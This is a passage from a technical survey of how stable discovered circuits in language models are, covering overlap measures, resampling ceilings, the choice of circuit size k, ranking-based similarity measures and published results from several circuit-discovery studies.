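Overlap rises steadily as weights are removed, and every value is at least ten times the chance level. But overlap between circuits for the two different tasks also rises, to an extent that Wu and colleagues call comparable to the overlap between quotation-mark templates. There is no obvious reason for those tasks to share an algorithm, so the increase alone doesn't show that sparsity pushes a model towards one circuit per task. Wu and colleagues suggest that sparser models may reuse more of their components for several purposes, which would make any two circuits look more alike. A smaller pool of working connections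 could have the same effect.

The rise therefore doesn't show that the templates came to share a mechanism. A widening gap between same-task and cross-task overlap would be better evidence. The else-or-elif figure rose by 0.087, against 0.036 for quotation marks, so the cross-task rise may not account for all of that increase. But even the sparsest model had less overlap between quotation-mark templates than either ordinary model. Making the activations sparse as well as the weights lowered that overlap further, from 0.31 to 0.21 in the models with 3.7 million nonzero weights.

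### The resampling ceiling

At best, circuits found from paraphrased inputs should be expected to overlap as much as circuits found from two samples with the same wording. This limit, the resampling ceiling, may be below a Jaccard index of 1. Feldhus and colleagues measured both overlaps in their study of why language models that grade text give inconsistent verdicts.

They tested five models on five tasks, each of which asks for a rating from 1 to 5: how grammatical a sentence is (CoLA), how well one statement follows from another (MNLI), how similar two sentences are (STS-B), how helpful a response is (RewardBench) and how positive a review is (Yelp). They used a version of EAP that also tracks positions in the text. They ranked the edges at each position, kept the top k and ignored position when comparing circuits.

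Their ceiling comes from the ten random half-splits described earlier. For each task, all the models had the same number of pairs, between 145 and 189. These are the mean Jaccard indices for the top 100 edges, in per cent:

| Model | CoLA | MNLI | STS-B | RewardBench | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6 | 61.7 | 75.2 | 43.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 43.3 | 77.5 |
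| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4 | – | 77.1 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34.9 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 25.6 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 33.6 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 28.7 | 34.3 |

Random subsets of the edges scored between 0.5% and 6.8%, so all these circuits are far more stable than uniform chance. But the ceiling ranges from 22% to 78%, so no single figure would suit every model and task.

Feldhus and colleagues tested their two paraphrases on three tasks in two models. The first paraphrase reworded the instruction, and the second also renamed the field labels. Each cell below gives the percentage overlap with the original circuit for the first paraphrase, then the second.

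| Model and task | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoLA | 62.7 / 38.8 | 67.6 / 50.0 | 73.0 / 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, STS-B | 62.1 / 17.7 | 59.6 / 31.6 | 66.5 / 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MNLI | 67.3 / 40.0 | 74.0 / 48.2 | 74.9 / 52.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, CoLA | 49.2 / 31.0 | 56.2 / 34.1 | 55.0 / 42.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, STS-B | 42.2 / 42.9 | 59.4 / 45.6 | 54.3 / 49.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, MNLI | 54.2 / 39.4 | 53.6 / 43.1 | 53.5 / 44.4 |

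For Qwen2.5-7B on MNLI, the top 200 edges overlapped by 74.9% after the instruction changed, compared with a random level below 5%. The split-half ceiling was 65–70%, so the new instruction changed the circuit no more than new data did. Renaming the labels lowered the overlap by another 19 points on average across the table, with drops ranging from 0 to 44 points.

### Placing a result between floor and ceiling

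One way to put a paraphrase result J on a common scale is

$$\text{position} = \frac{J - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

which is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. Take Qwen2.5-7B on STS-B with the top 100 edges, where the ceiling is 75.2%. Feldhus and colleagues put the random level at no more than 5% and the overlap between different rating tasks at 24–49%.

| Floor | New instruction (59.6%) | New labels too (31.6%) |
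|---|---|---|
| Random edges, 5% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Other rating tasks, 24% | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Other rating tasks, 49% | 0.40 | −0.66 |

Compared with random edges, the circuit seems to persist to some extent through both changes. Compared with the overlap between circuits for different tasks, the second result is either barely above the floor or well below it. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest edge overlap between tasks among the models compared, which suggests its floor is towards the upper end of the range. This floor is demanding because the tasks are related and all ask for a rating. Still, after the labels changed, the STS-B circuit may have resembled the original no more than a circuit for a different rating task would.

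The ceiling is also an estimate, with a standard deviation of 5 points over the ten splits. Moving it by 5 points in either direction puts the new-instruction result between 0.63 and 0.77, rather than at 0.70, with the 24% floor, and between 0.34 and 0.50, rather than at 0.40, with the 49% floor. The closer the floor is to the ceiling, the more noise affects the position. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because all ten splits use the same prompts. Reporting the three overlaps themselves, with the position as a supplement, is therefore better.

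A low ceiling can make a poor result look good. For Gemma-3-12B on CoLA, the overlap after both changes was 34.1%, so the circuits shared only about half their edges. Yet this is 98% of the ceiling, which was 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's overlap on STS-B was 59.6%, but that is only 79% of its ceiling. Judged by these ratios alone, the Gemma circuit would seem more robust.

The same Gemma circuit had an overlap of 56.2% when only the instruction changed, far above the split-half figure that was supposed to be its ceiling. The likely reason is that each half contained only about 72 prompt pairs, while the paraphrase comparison used all 145, probably with the same sentences in both wordings. Feldhus and colleagues give the ceiling for these six combinations as 65–80%, which doesn't match their own split-half figure for this circuit.

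The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict a full test's reliability from its two halves, can partly correct for sample size. Feldhus and colleagues apply it when they compare circuits layer by layer. It turns a split-half value J into 2J/(1 + J), which raises the Gemma ceiling from 34.9% to 52%, still below 56.2%. The formula is meant for correlations and isn't guaranteed to work for the Jaccard index, but it does fairly well on the Yelp reviews mentioned earlier. From Gemma-3-12B's 22.4% on 145 pairs, its general version predicts 50% for 500 pairs, close to the measured 46.5%.

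A low ceiling can have causes other than noisy data. Feldhus and colleagues suspect that Gemma-3-27B has several equivalent routes to the same rating, and that circuit discovery finds different ones in different halves of the data. On CoLA, the model's split-half circuits overlapped by 65% on nodes but only 34% on edges. That fits their explanation, but telling how much of the 65% is meaningful would require a floor matched by layer and type.

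A crossed design avoids the mismatch in sample size. It splits the data into halves A and B and finds one circuit for A in the original wording, one for B in the original wording and one for B in the new wording. The overlap between the first two circuits is the ceiling, and the overlap between the first and third is the paraphrase result. Both comparisons use equally large samples with no texts in common, so on average any difference between them is due to the wording.

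## How does the choice of k change the measured stability?

When Feldhus and colleagues reworded a sentence-similarity prompt and renamed its field labels, Qwen2.5-7B's top 50 edges overlapped with the original top 50 by 17.7%. With the same model and prompts, the top 200 edges overlapped by 42.4%. Chance explains little of this rise, since random sets of edges never overlapped by more than 6.8%.

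### Near-ties at the cut

Under a top-k rule, a small difference in score can decide whether a component is included in the circuit. Whether noise changes the circuit therefore depends mostly on the components whose scores are close to the cutoff.

Suppose that a component's average score in one run varies around its true mean with a standard error s, and let Δ be the gap between the true scores of the components ranked k and k + 1. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, a run puts these two in the wrong order with probability

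$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Two runs disagree about the order if exactly one of them gets it wrong, which has probability 2q(1 − q).

| Gap (Δ), in standard errors | One run swaps the pair | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% |
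| 4 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Méloux and colleagues measured how noisy the scores are in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score from prompt to prompt was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. Over 100 prompts, the standard error would then be about 5% of the score for exact patching and at least 10% for many edges under EAP. If two edges' true scores differ by 10%, the gap is two standard errors in the first case and at most one in the second, so two runs disagree 14% of the time with exact patching and 36% or more with EAP. (The real figures may be lower, because two edges often both score higher on the same prompts, and noise that they share doesn't change their order.)

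In a large graph, dozens of edges may compete for the last few places. A component whose true score is x standard errors above the cut gets in with probability Φ(x), so the chance that a given run includes it and another leaves it out is Φ(x)[1 − Φ(x)]. Let m be the number of components within one standard error above the cut, and assume that components are equally dense for some distance on both sides. Adding up the chances gives the expected number of components in one circuit but not in the other:

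$$k - r \approx m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)\,[1-\Phi(x)]\,dx = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,m$$

The Jaccard index is then roughly (k − 0.56m)/(k + 0.56m), where m is the number of components within one standard error above the cut. For 200-edge circuits, it is 0.95 if m is 10 and 0.75 if m is 50. If the cut falls in a gap several standard errors wide, the circuit includes the same components every time, even if noise changes their order within it.

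This also means that overlap needn't rise as circuits grow. Suppose the true score at rank j is proportional to 1/j. The fraction of each circuit that isn't shared between runs is about 0.56 times the ratio of standard error to score at the cut. If the standard error is always 10% of the score, about 6% of each circuit changes from run to run, whatever its size. But if every edge has the same standard error, weaker edges are noisier relative to their scores, so larger circuits are less stable until they are large enough for chance overlap to be substantial.

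### A worked curve

Suppose that, of ten attention heads, three have a true score of 0.9, five have 0.4 and two have 0.1. Suppose also that noise puts tied heads in a random order but never moves a head from one group to another. We can then calculate the expected overlap between two runs exactly. The last column gives the circuit's share of the total score, as a rough proxy for faithfulness.

| k | Mean Jaccard | Mean Kuncheva | Share of total score |
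|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 55% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 88% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 | undefined | 100% |

Stability is perfect at k = 3 and k = 8, where the cutoff falls between groups of heads, and lower at every other k. At k = 4, for example, the fourth place goes at random to one of five equal heads. The same method would therefore look perfectly stable in a study of three-head circuits and mediocre in a study of five-head circuits, although the scores are equally noisy in both cases. A stable circuit can also leave out much of what matters, since the three-head circuit accounts for only 55% of the total score.

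The bottom rows show circuits that contain all or nearly all of the heads. At k = 9, the Jaccard index is 0.90, but two random nine-head circuits would average 0.82, and the Kuncheva index is only 0.44. At k = 10, every run returns the whole model, so the Jaccard index is 1 by construction, and the Kuncheva and Nogueira indices are both 0/0 because there is no selection left to measure. Once circuits contain more than half of the p candidates, the Jaccard index can't fall below (2k − p)/p.

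### Four ways to set the size

Instead of fixing k, researchers sometimes keep every component above some score, add components until the circuit is faithful enough, or let ACDC prune until any further removal would do too much damage.

| Rule | Same in every run | Why the size can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed k | The number of edges requested | The method then removes dead-end edges |
| Score threshold | The lowest score that gets an edge in | All scores can rise or fall together |
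| Faithfulness target | How much of the behaviour the circuit must reproduce | Faithfulness may improve slowly or unevenly as edges are added |
| ACDC's threshold τ | How much damage removing an edge may do | Each removal changes the effect of later ones |

Fixing k comes closest to keeping circuit size constant. Wu and colleagues requested 826 edges for each of two subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. After pruning, the circuits had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. Circuits of those sizes could have scored as high as 0.94, so nearly all the disagreement came from which edges they contained. The main reason is probably that the prompts came from different templates.

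**A score threshold** can change the circuit even when the ranking of edges stays the same. Suppose again that scores are proportional to 1/j, and that one sample gives every edge a 10% higher score. A fixed threshold then includes about 10% more edges, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.91. If the scores fall off more slowly, in proportion to 1/√j, the second circuit is 21% larger and the index is 0.83. Top-k selection would return identical circuits in both cases.

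Such shifts are likely in practice, most clearly for CEAP (conductance-based EAP), Wu and colleagues' reweighted version of EAP-IG. The CEAP scores of any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output add up to the total change in the model's preference between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A sample of prompts on which the model has a stronger preference therefore has a higher total score. Dividing every score by the total before applying the threshold would remove this effect, but not differences in how the total is spread over the edges.

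**A faithfulness target** makes the circuit's size depend on how faithfulness changes as edges are added. If faithfulness is nearly flat around the target, a small change in faithfulness can move the stopping point by hundreds of edges. For some of their comparisons, Wu and colleagues chose the size at which mean unfaithfulness, the distance between the faithfulness score and 1, fell below 0.2. GPT-2 small did not reach that threshold on IOI even with 6,000 edges, so they stopped at that size.

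For single prompts, the curve can also be very uneven. On one subject-verb agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with only 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits. Values this extreme mostly occur when the full model's preference barely changes between the corrupted and clean versions of a prompt, because faithfulness divides by that change, which magnifies small errors. A rule that stopped at the first acceptable size could return a tiny circuit for one prompt and a huge one for a similar prompt. Wu and colleagues propose a "pessimistic" measure, the worst unfaithfulness at the current size or any larger one, which never gets worse as edges are added. Averaging over many prompts also makes the curve smoother.

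ACDC's τ is sensitive to scale in the same way as a score threshold, because a sample on which every removal does more damage yields a larger circuit. But ACDC's decisions also depend on one another, so a circuit that changes size may also take a different route through the model. Researchers can't correct for this afterwards by cutting a ranked list at another point, but they can adjust τ in each run until the circuits are about the same size.

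When sizes differ, a Jaccard index mixes disagreement about how many components belong with disagreement about which ones. Méloux and colleagues' tests of method settings on greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct illustrate both. They compared each circuit with a median circuit of 28 edges. Here are three of the comparisons, with the shared edges worked out from the scores:

| Edges in the circuit | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard | Containment |
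|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The median circuit contains every edge of the first circuit plus 12 more, so their overlap score is below 1 only because they differ in size. Both came from the same version of EAP-IG, but one run replaced ablated activations with values from a corrupted prompt and the other with averages. The third circuit is about the same size as the first but shares few edges with the median, so it differs from the median mainly in which edges it contains.

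Averaging overlap across circuits of very different sizes, as in Mahale's study, can produce a figure that reflects size more than stability. If the researchers have kept the edge scores, the simplest remedy is to cut every run at the same k and recompute the overlap.

### Plotting stability against k

No single k is obviously right, so one can plot the overlap at many values of k. Wu and colleagues did this for EAP-IG and CEAP on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. For each template, they found circuits from four samples and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the six pairwise overlaps against the number of edges.

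The finding that CEAP's circuits overlap at least as much as EAP-IG's comes from these curves. The curves are better evidence than a comparison at one size, where one method's cut might happen to fall in a gap and the other's on a flat stretch. Still, each curve uses only four samples, so small differences between the curves don't mean much.

A method could also get a perfect stability curve by returning the same circuit for every task, so Wu and colleagues plotted unfaithfulness against edge count. CEAP reached low unfaithfulness, which rules out this explanation, but overall it was neither clearly more nor clearly less faithful than EAP-IG. In GPT-2 XL, it reached low unfaithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, while the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive.

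For the weight-sparse code models described earlier, Wu and colleagues instead reported overlap at a single size, about 5.2% of the edges. They had a good reason not to choose the size by faithfulness, because although all the circuits were very faithful, their unfaithfulness differed by up to two orders of magnitude. The finding that overlap between templates rises with sparsity therefore applies to circuits of that size. Sparser models might concentrate their important edges differently, which would move the near-ties to another part of the ranking. Only a curve of overlap against circuit size could show whether the trend holds at other sizes.

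Feldhus and colleagues measured overlap at k = 50, 100 and 200, and how it changed with k depended on which part of the prompt changed. With new field labels, overlap rose at both steps for all six combinations of model and task. When only the instruction changed, it rose at both steps for just two of the six and fell slightly at both for one.

It is tempting to reduce a curve to one number. Mueller and colleagues do this for faithfulness in the MIB benchmark, because they don't want the choice of threshold to affect comparisons between methods. They measure faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate two areas:

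$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_\kappa)\,d\kappa, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_\kappa)|\,d\kappa$$

Here κ is the proportion of edges kept, and $C_\kappa$ is the circuit of that size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher if circuits perform well at many sizes, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower if they closely match the full model.

Integrating stability over the proportion of edges works badly. Circuits with more than a fifth of the edges get 80% of the weight and those with less than 2% get only 2%, although researchers usually want to interpret small circuits. The Jaccard index also approaches 1 as circuits approach the full model, regardless of the method. Averaging the Kuncheva index over a logarithmic scale of sizes, excluding the full model, would be more informative. Showing the full stability curve next to the faithfulness curve is better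 still, because readers can see whether any size is both stable and faithful.

### Comparing rankings and scores

Another option is to compare full rankings without choosing a k. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection* (Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of output: a full ranking, a top-k set, and a top-k list that keeps its order. The Jaccard and Kuncheva indices apply to top-k sets and don't use anything else the method computed.

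**Spearman's correlation** compares full rankings. If $d_e$ is the difference between edge e's ranks in two runs, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_e d_e^2}{p(p^2-1)}$$

In *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown prove that the mean of ρ over all pairs of runs equals 1 − V / ((p² − 1)/12), where V is the variance of a component's rank across runs, averaged over the p components. The later Nogueira index has the same form but uses zeros and ones instead of ranks. Mean ρ averages 0 for random rankings, so it needs no separate correction for chance.

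Spearman's ρ over all edges is nearly useless for judging sparse circuits. If two runs rank GPT-2 small's top 500 edges identically and put the other 31,991 in random order, their 500-edge circuits are the same, but ρ is only about 0.05. If the second run instead swaps the first run's top 500 with its next 500 and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged, the circuits share no edges, but ρ is 0.99996.

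**Rank-biased overlap** gives the top of the list more weight. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some entries in common. Let $A_d$ be the number of components that appear in the top d of both rankings, divided by d. Then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\theta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} \theta^{\,d-1} A_d$$

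where θ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence. $A_d$ is just the shared fraction r/k for circuits of size d, so rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the stability curve over every possible k. The average depth is 1/(1 − θ), which means 10 for θ = 0.9 and 200 for θ = 0.995. The measure doesn't remove the choice of k so much as soften it, because one still has to decide how far down the list matters. It also isn't corrected for chance. Two random rankings score roughly the average depth divided by p, which is 0.006 for 32,491 edges at a depth of 200 but 0.14 for 144 heads at a depth of 20.

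Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, show that breaking ties by a fixed label, such as a document's ID, inflates the rank-biased overlap score because tied items then appear in the same order in both lists. This could easily happen with circuits made of learned features. Features inactive on both the clean and the corrupted prompts all score exactly zero, and if the software sorts tied features by index, two runs will seem to agree on their order. Corsi and Urbano derive a version of the score that averages agreement over all possible orders of the tied items, without having to list those orders.

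Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell also want disagreements at the top to count more. They turn each ranking into probabilities that decrease down the list, then compare these using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart distributions are. Their method handles all three kinds of output and can compare groups of runs at once, but the lists must be the same length.

**The weighted Jaccard index**, defined earlier, uses the scores instead of the ranks, so it needs no cut-off either. If one run's scores are all 10% higher than the other's, the index is 0.91 even though their relative sizes are the same. Dividing each run's scores by their total first corrects for this. A long tail of irrelevant edges can also dominate the result. If every score were noise, normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the index would still be about √2 − 1, or 0.41. Shuffling one run's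 scores among the edges gives a suitable floor for comparison.

Measured stability depends on whether we compare edges' scores or their rankings. In the first example, the four edges' scores hardly changed between runs 1 and 2, but B and C swapped places in the ranking.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Jaccard, k = 1 | 1 |
| Jaccard, k = 2 | 0.33 |
| Jaccard, k = 3 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.80 |
| Rank-biased overlap, θ = 0.5 | 0.88 |
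| Weighted Jaccard | 0.94 |

The rank-biased overlap assumes complete agreement beyond the end of the list. The last three measures all reflect that very little changed. But a researcher who publishes the circuit for k = 2 makes a claim about B that the second run doesn't support, and only the Jaccard index at k = 2 shows this clearly. Rankings and scores are best for judging the method's estimates, while a set index such as the Jaccard index, computed at the published size, is best for judging the published circuit.

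### Choosing k for its stability

Picking the k at the peak of a stability curve and reporting the stability there will usually give a figure that is too high. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a stability score computed from resampled data is a random variable. The highest of several such scores is therefore likely to have been raised by chance.

Suppose ten sizes all have a true stability of 0.60 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the estimates were independent, the highest would average 0.68. Scores at neighbouring sizes come from the same runs and tend to move together, so the bias is usually smaller than 0.08, but it doesn't disappear. Cutting at the largest gap in the scores has the same problem, because the largest observed gap tends to be wider than the true one.

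To keep a lucky peak from inflating the reported stability, one can choose k with some runs and measure stability with others. For example, one could draw ten samples of prompts, plot stability and faithfulness against k, choose a size, and then find circuits of that size on ten new samples. The reported stability at the chosen k is the overlap among the new circuits only. If it is much lower than the peak of the original stability curve, the peak was probably luck.

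The new runs must use new prompts, because holding out some bootstrap resamples of a single dataset doesn't help much. Suppose the true scores are evenly spaced, but the dataset's average scores happen to have a gap after the 180th edge. Each resample's scores vary around those averages, so the gap tends to reappear in the held-out resamples, and k = 180 looks stable again. Researchers with a fixed dataset should therefore split the prompts first, then resample within each part.

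Even with new prompts, stability shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing k. The Jaccard index would be highest for the full model, and the Kuncheva index might be highest for a few strong components that account for only part of the behaviour, like the three heads in the worked example. It is safer to set a minimum faithfulness in advance and look for a stable size only among the circuits that meet it.

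## How stable have discovered circuits turned out to be?

An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly. Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than prompts and found the standard deviation mentioned earlier, about half the mean. Better scoring can't remove this variation, because the model relies on an edge more for some prompts than for others. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, an edge with this much variation has an effect with its usual sign on about 98% of prompts. EAP's estimates had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects, but the means shrank more, so the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Under the same assumption, the estimates for those edges would have the wrong sign on at least 16% of prompts.

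### Resampled prompts, new datasets and paraphrases

To see how this affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each model and task, they found a circuit on each of 100 bootstrap resamples of a dataset and compared all 4,950 pairs. A second test used new datasets of the same general kind, and a third used paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each test. The edge counts come from a single run on the original data, so they only indicate typical circuit size.

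| Task and model | Edges | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
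| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The lowest bootstrap figure, 0.33, means that two circuits share at most half their edges on average. The figure for GPT-2 small on IOI, 0.67, means that they share at most 80%. Correcting for chance changes almost nothing, because two random sets of 20 edges out of 32,491 would hardly ever overlap, so the Kuncheva index for GPT-2 small on IOI is also at most about 0.80.

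The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement isn't informative, because the circuit is a single edge and every run found the same one. Méloux and colleagues also report a divergence of exactly zero between this circuit's predictions and the full model's, which seems inconsistent with the 8% of prompts on which the two differ. Without this row, the means are 0.50 for bootstrap resampling and 0.76 for new datasets.

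The paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement because Méloux and colleagues thought the prompts too simple to paraphrase. Resampling changes circuits more than paraphrasing does, and this omission makes the difference look smaller than it is. On the five combinations that all three tests cover, the means are 0.43 for bootstrap resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning. This is hard to accept as it stands, since a new dataset also has sampling noise. Bootstrapping can give somewhat lower overlap than fresh samples, but probably not enough to explain the difference between 0.74 and 0.42 in the first row. Faithfulness doesn't explain it either, since the circuits in that row disagreed with the full model on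 21% to 24% of prompts in all three tests. The tests may have used different sample sizes or produced circuits of different sizes, but this is a guess.

They also conclude that larger models have less stable circuits, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mainly from IOI, since greater-than has no row for GPT-2 small and the other GPT-2 circuit has only one edge. Under bootstrap resampling, stability on IOI drops sharply with model size, from 0.67 to 0.39 and 0.34. But with new datasets, Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.86, close to GPT-2 small's 0.88.

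The Llama circuits are tiny compared with those in most circuit research. Across seven combinations of method settings, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Two seven-edge circuits have a Jaccard index of 0.40 if they share four edges and 0.27 if they share three, so the mean bootstrap scores on IOI correspond to only three or four changed edges. Many of these circuits also reproduce the model's behaviour badly. In the bootstrap test, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two-thirds of IOI prompts and at least three-quarters of agreement prompts. Instability in circuits that don't explain the behaviour is weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do.

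The more faithful circuits, which are better evidence, were also unstable. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, yet on average at least a fifth of their edges changed between resamples. The two Llama models' greater-than circuits disagreed on 21%, and at least two-fifths of their edges changed. Among all eight bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit reached 0.8, which Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

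### Changes of method

Next, Méloux and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and varied the discovery method. For each model and task they compared the resulting circuits with a median circuit. Seven comparisons scored below 0.1. Earlier sections described two of them, and here are the other five, with the shared edges worked out from the scores:

| Model and task | Method | Edges | Edges in the median circuit | Shared | Jaccard |
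|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | Median over prompts | 10 | 28 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | EAP-IG on activations | 117 | 7 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | Gradient at two points only | 448 | 7 | 7 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG on activations | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | EAP-IG on activations | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

"EAP-IG on activations" gradually changes each component's activation from its corrupted value to its clean one, whereas the usual version gradually changes the input, which in turn changes the activations. Four of the seven low scores come from the activation variant.

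Some of these low scores arise mainly because the methods disagree about how many edges belong in the circuit. The 448-edge circuit contains every edge of the seven-edge one, so 0.02 is the highest possible index for circuits of these sizes. The 117-edge circuit contains five of the seven. The greater-than circuit in the first row shows more clearly that methods can disagree about which edges matter, because seven of its ten edges are missing from a circuit nearly three times its size.

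That first circuit, which has ten edges, comes from taking the median score over prompts and replacing ablated activations with corrupted ones, while the median circuit comes from summing scores and using average activations. Combining summed scores with corrupted activations nearly separates the effects of these two changes. With that combination, the method returned 16 edges, all of them in the median circuit. The ten-edge circuit can share at most three of those edges, so changing the aggregation rule alone produces a Jaccard index of at most 0.13.

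The same change had no effect in GPT-2 small on IOI. The usual version of EAP-IG returned the same 20 edges whether it summed the scores or took their median, and also when averages replaced the corrupted activations. How much a setting matters therefore depends on the model and the task.

Méloux and colleagues also varied many settings at once, along with how they resampled the prompts, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, so the runs concentrated on a small part of the model. Within that part, the circuits overlapped much less. Only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the published list of frequencies has just four above 80% (a caption gives the number as seven). The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits.

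In a further test, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, at nine levels from 0.01 to 5. Overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a noise level of about 0.2. As with the choice of corrupted prompt, the noise level may need to match before circuits from two studies of the same task can be compared.

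### Single prompts and their templates

Averaging over prompts can hide differences between them, so Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They used CEAP, their reweighted version of EAP-IG, and tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than. They compared the circuits by Jaccard index and separately mapped the prompts using each prompt's full edge ranking.

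Wu and colleagues found the clearest result in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. The map of edge rankings showed the same division, so the division didn't depend on where the researchers cut off the ranking. They also found template-dependent circuits on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

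The two circuits described earlier with a Jaccard index of only 0.13 still share 164 edges, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Their Pearson correlation is 0.21. One circuit comes from the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and", which calls for a plural verb. The other comes from "The teachers the parent", the start of a phrase like "the teachers the parent likes", which calls for a singular one.

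Wu and colleagues ran each prompt through its own circuit and through the other prompt's circuit. The numbers below are the probability of correct verbs minus the probability of incorrect verbs.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

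The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the second. This is a single pair, chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

The two groups of circuits that GPT-2 small uses for verb agreement may reflect where the noun that determines the verb appears in the prompt, although Wu and colleagues don't test this. In six of the fifteen sentence templates, that noun is the last word, so its grammatical number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine, more words follow the noun, and attention heads have to carry that information forward, which requires different edges. If the two groups follow this division, templates treated as the same task differ in a way that matters to any model of this kind.

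Franco and colleagues found families of circuits on IOI with a very different method, ACC++. It uses no corrupted prompts and has no k to set. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and asks why each relevant attention head attends from one token to another. The procedure for each head is:

1. Split the signal reaching the head into contributions from each earlier component.
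2. Split each contribution again by channel, meaning a direction in activation space that the head uses when it compares two tokens.
3. Remove the most important contributions one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold.
4. Add the removed contributions to the circuit as edges, and repeat the process for the heads they came from.

The dataset had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in ABBA prompts ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") and second in BABA prompts ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to"). For each model, Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every prompt it answered correctly. The circuits averaged 154 edges in GPT-2 small, 147 in Pythia-160M and 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

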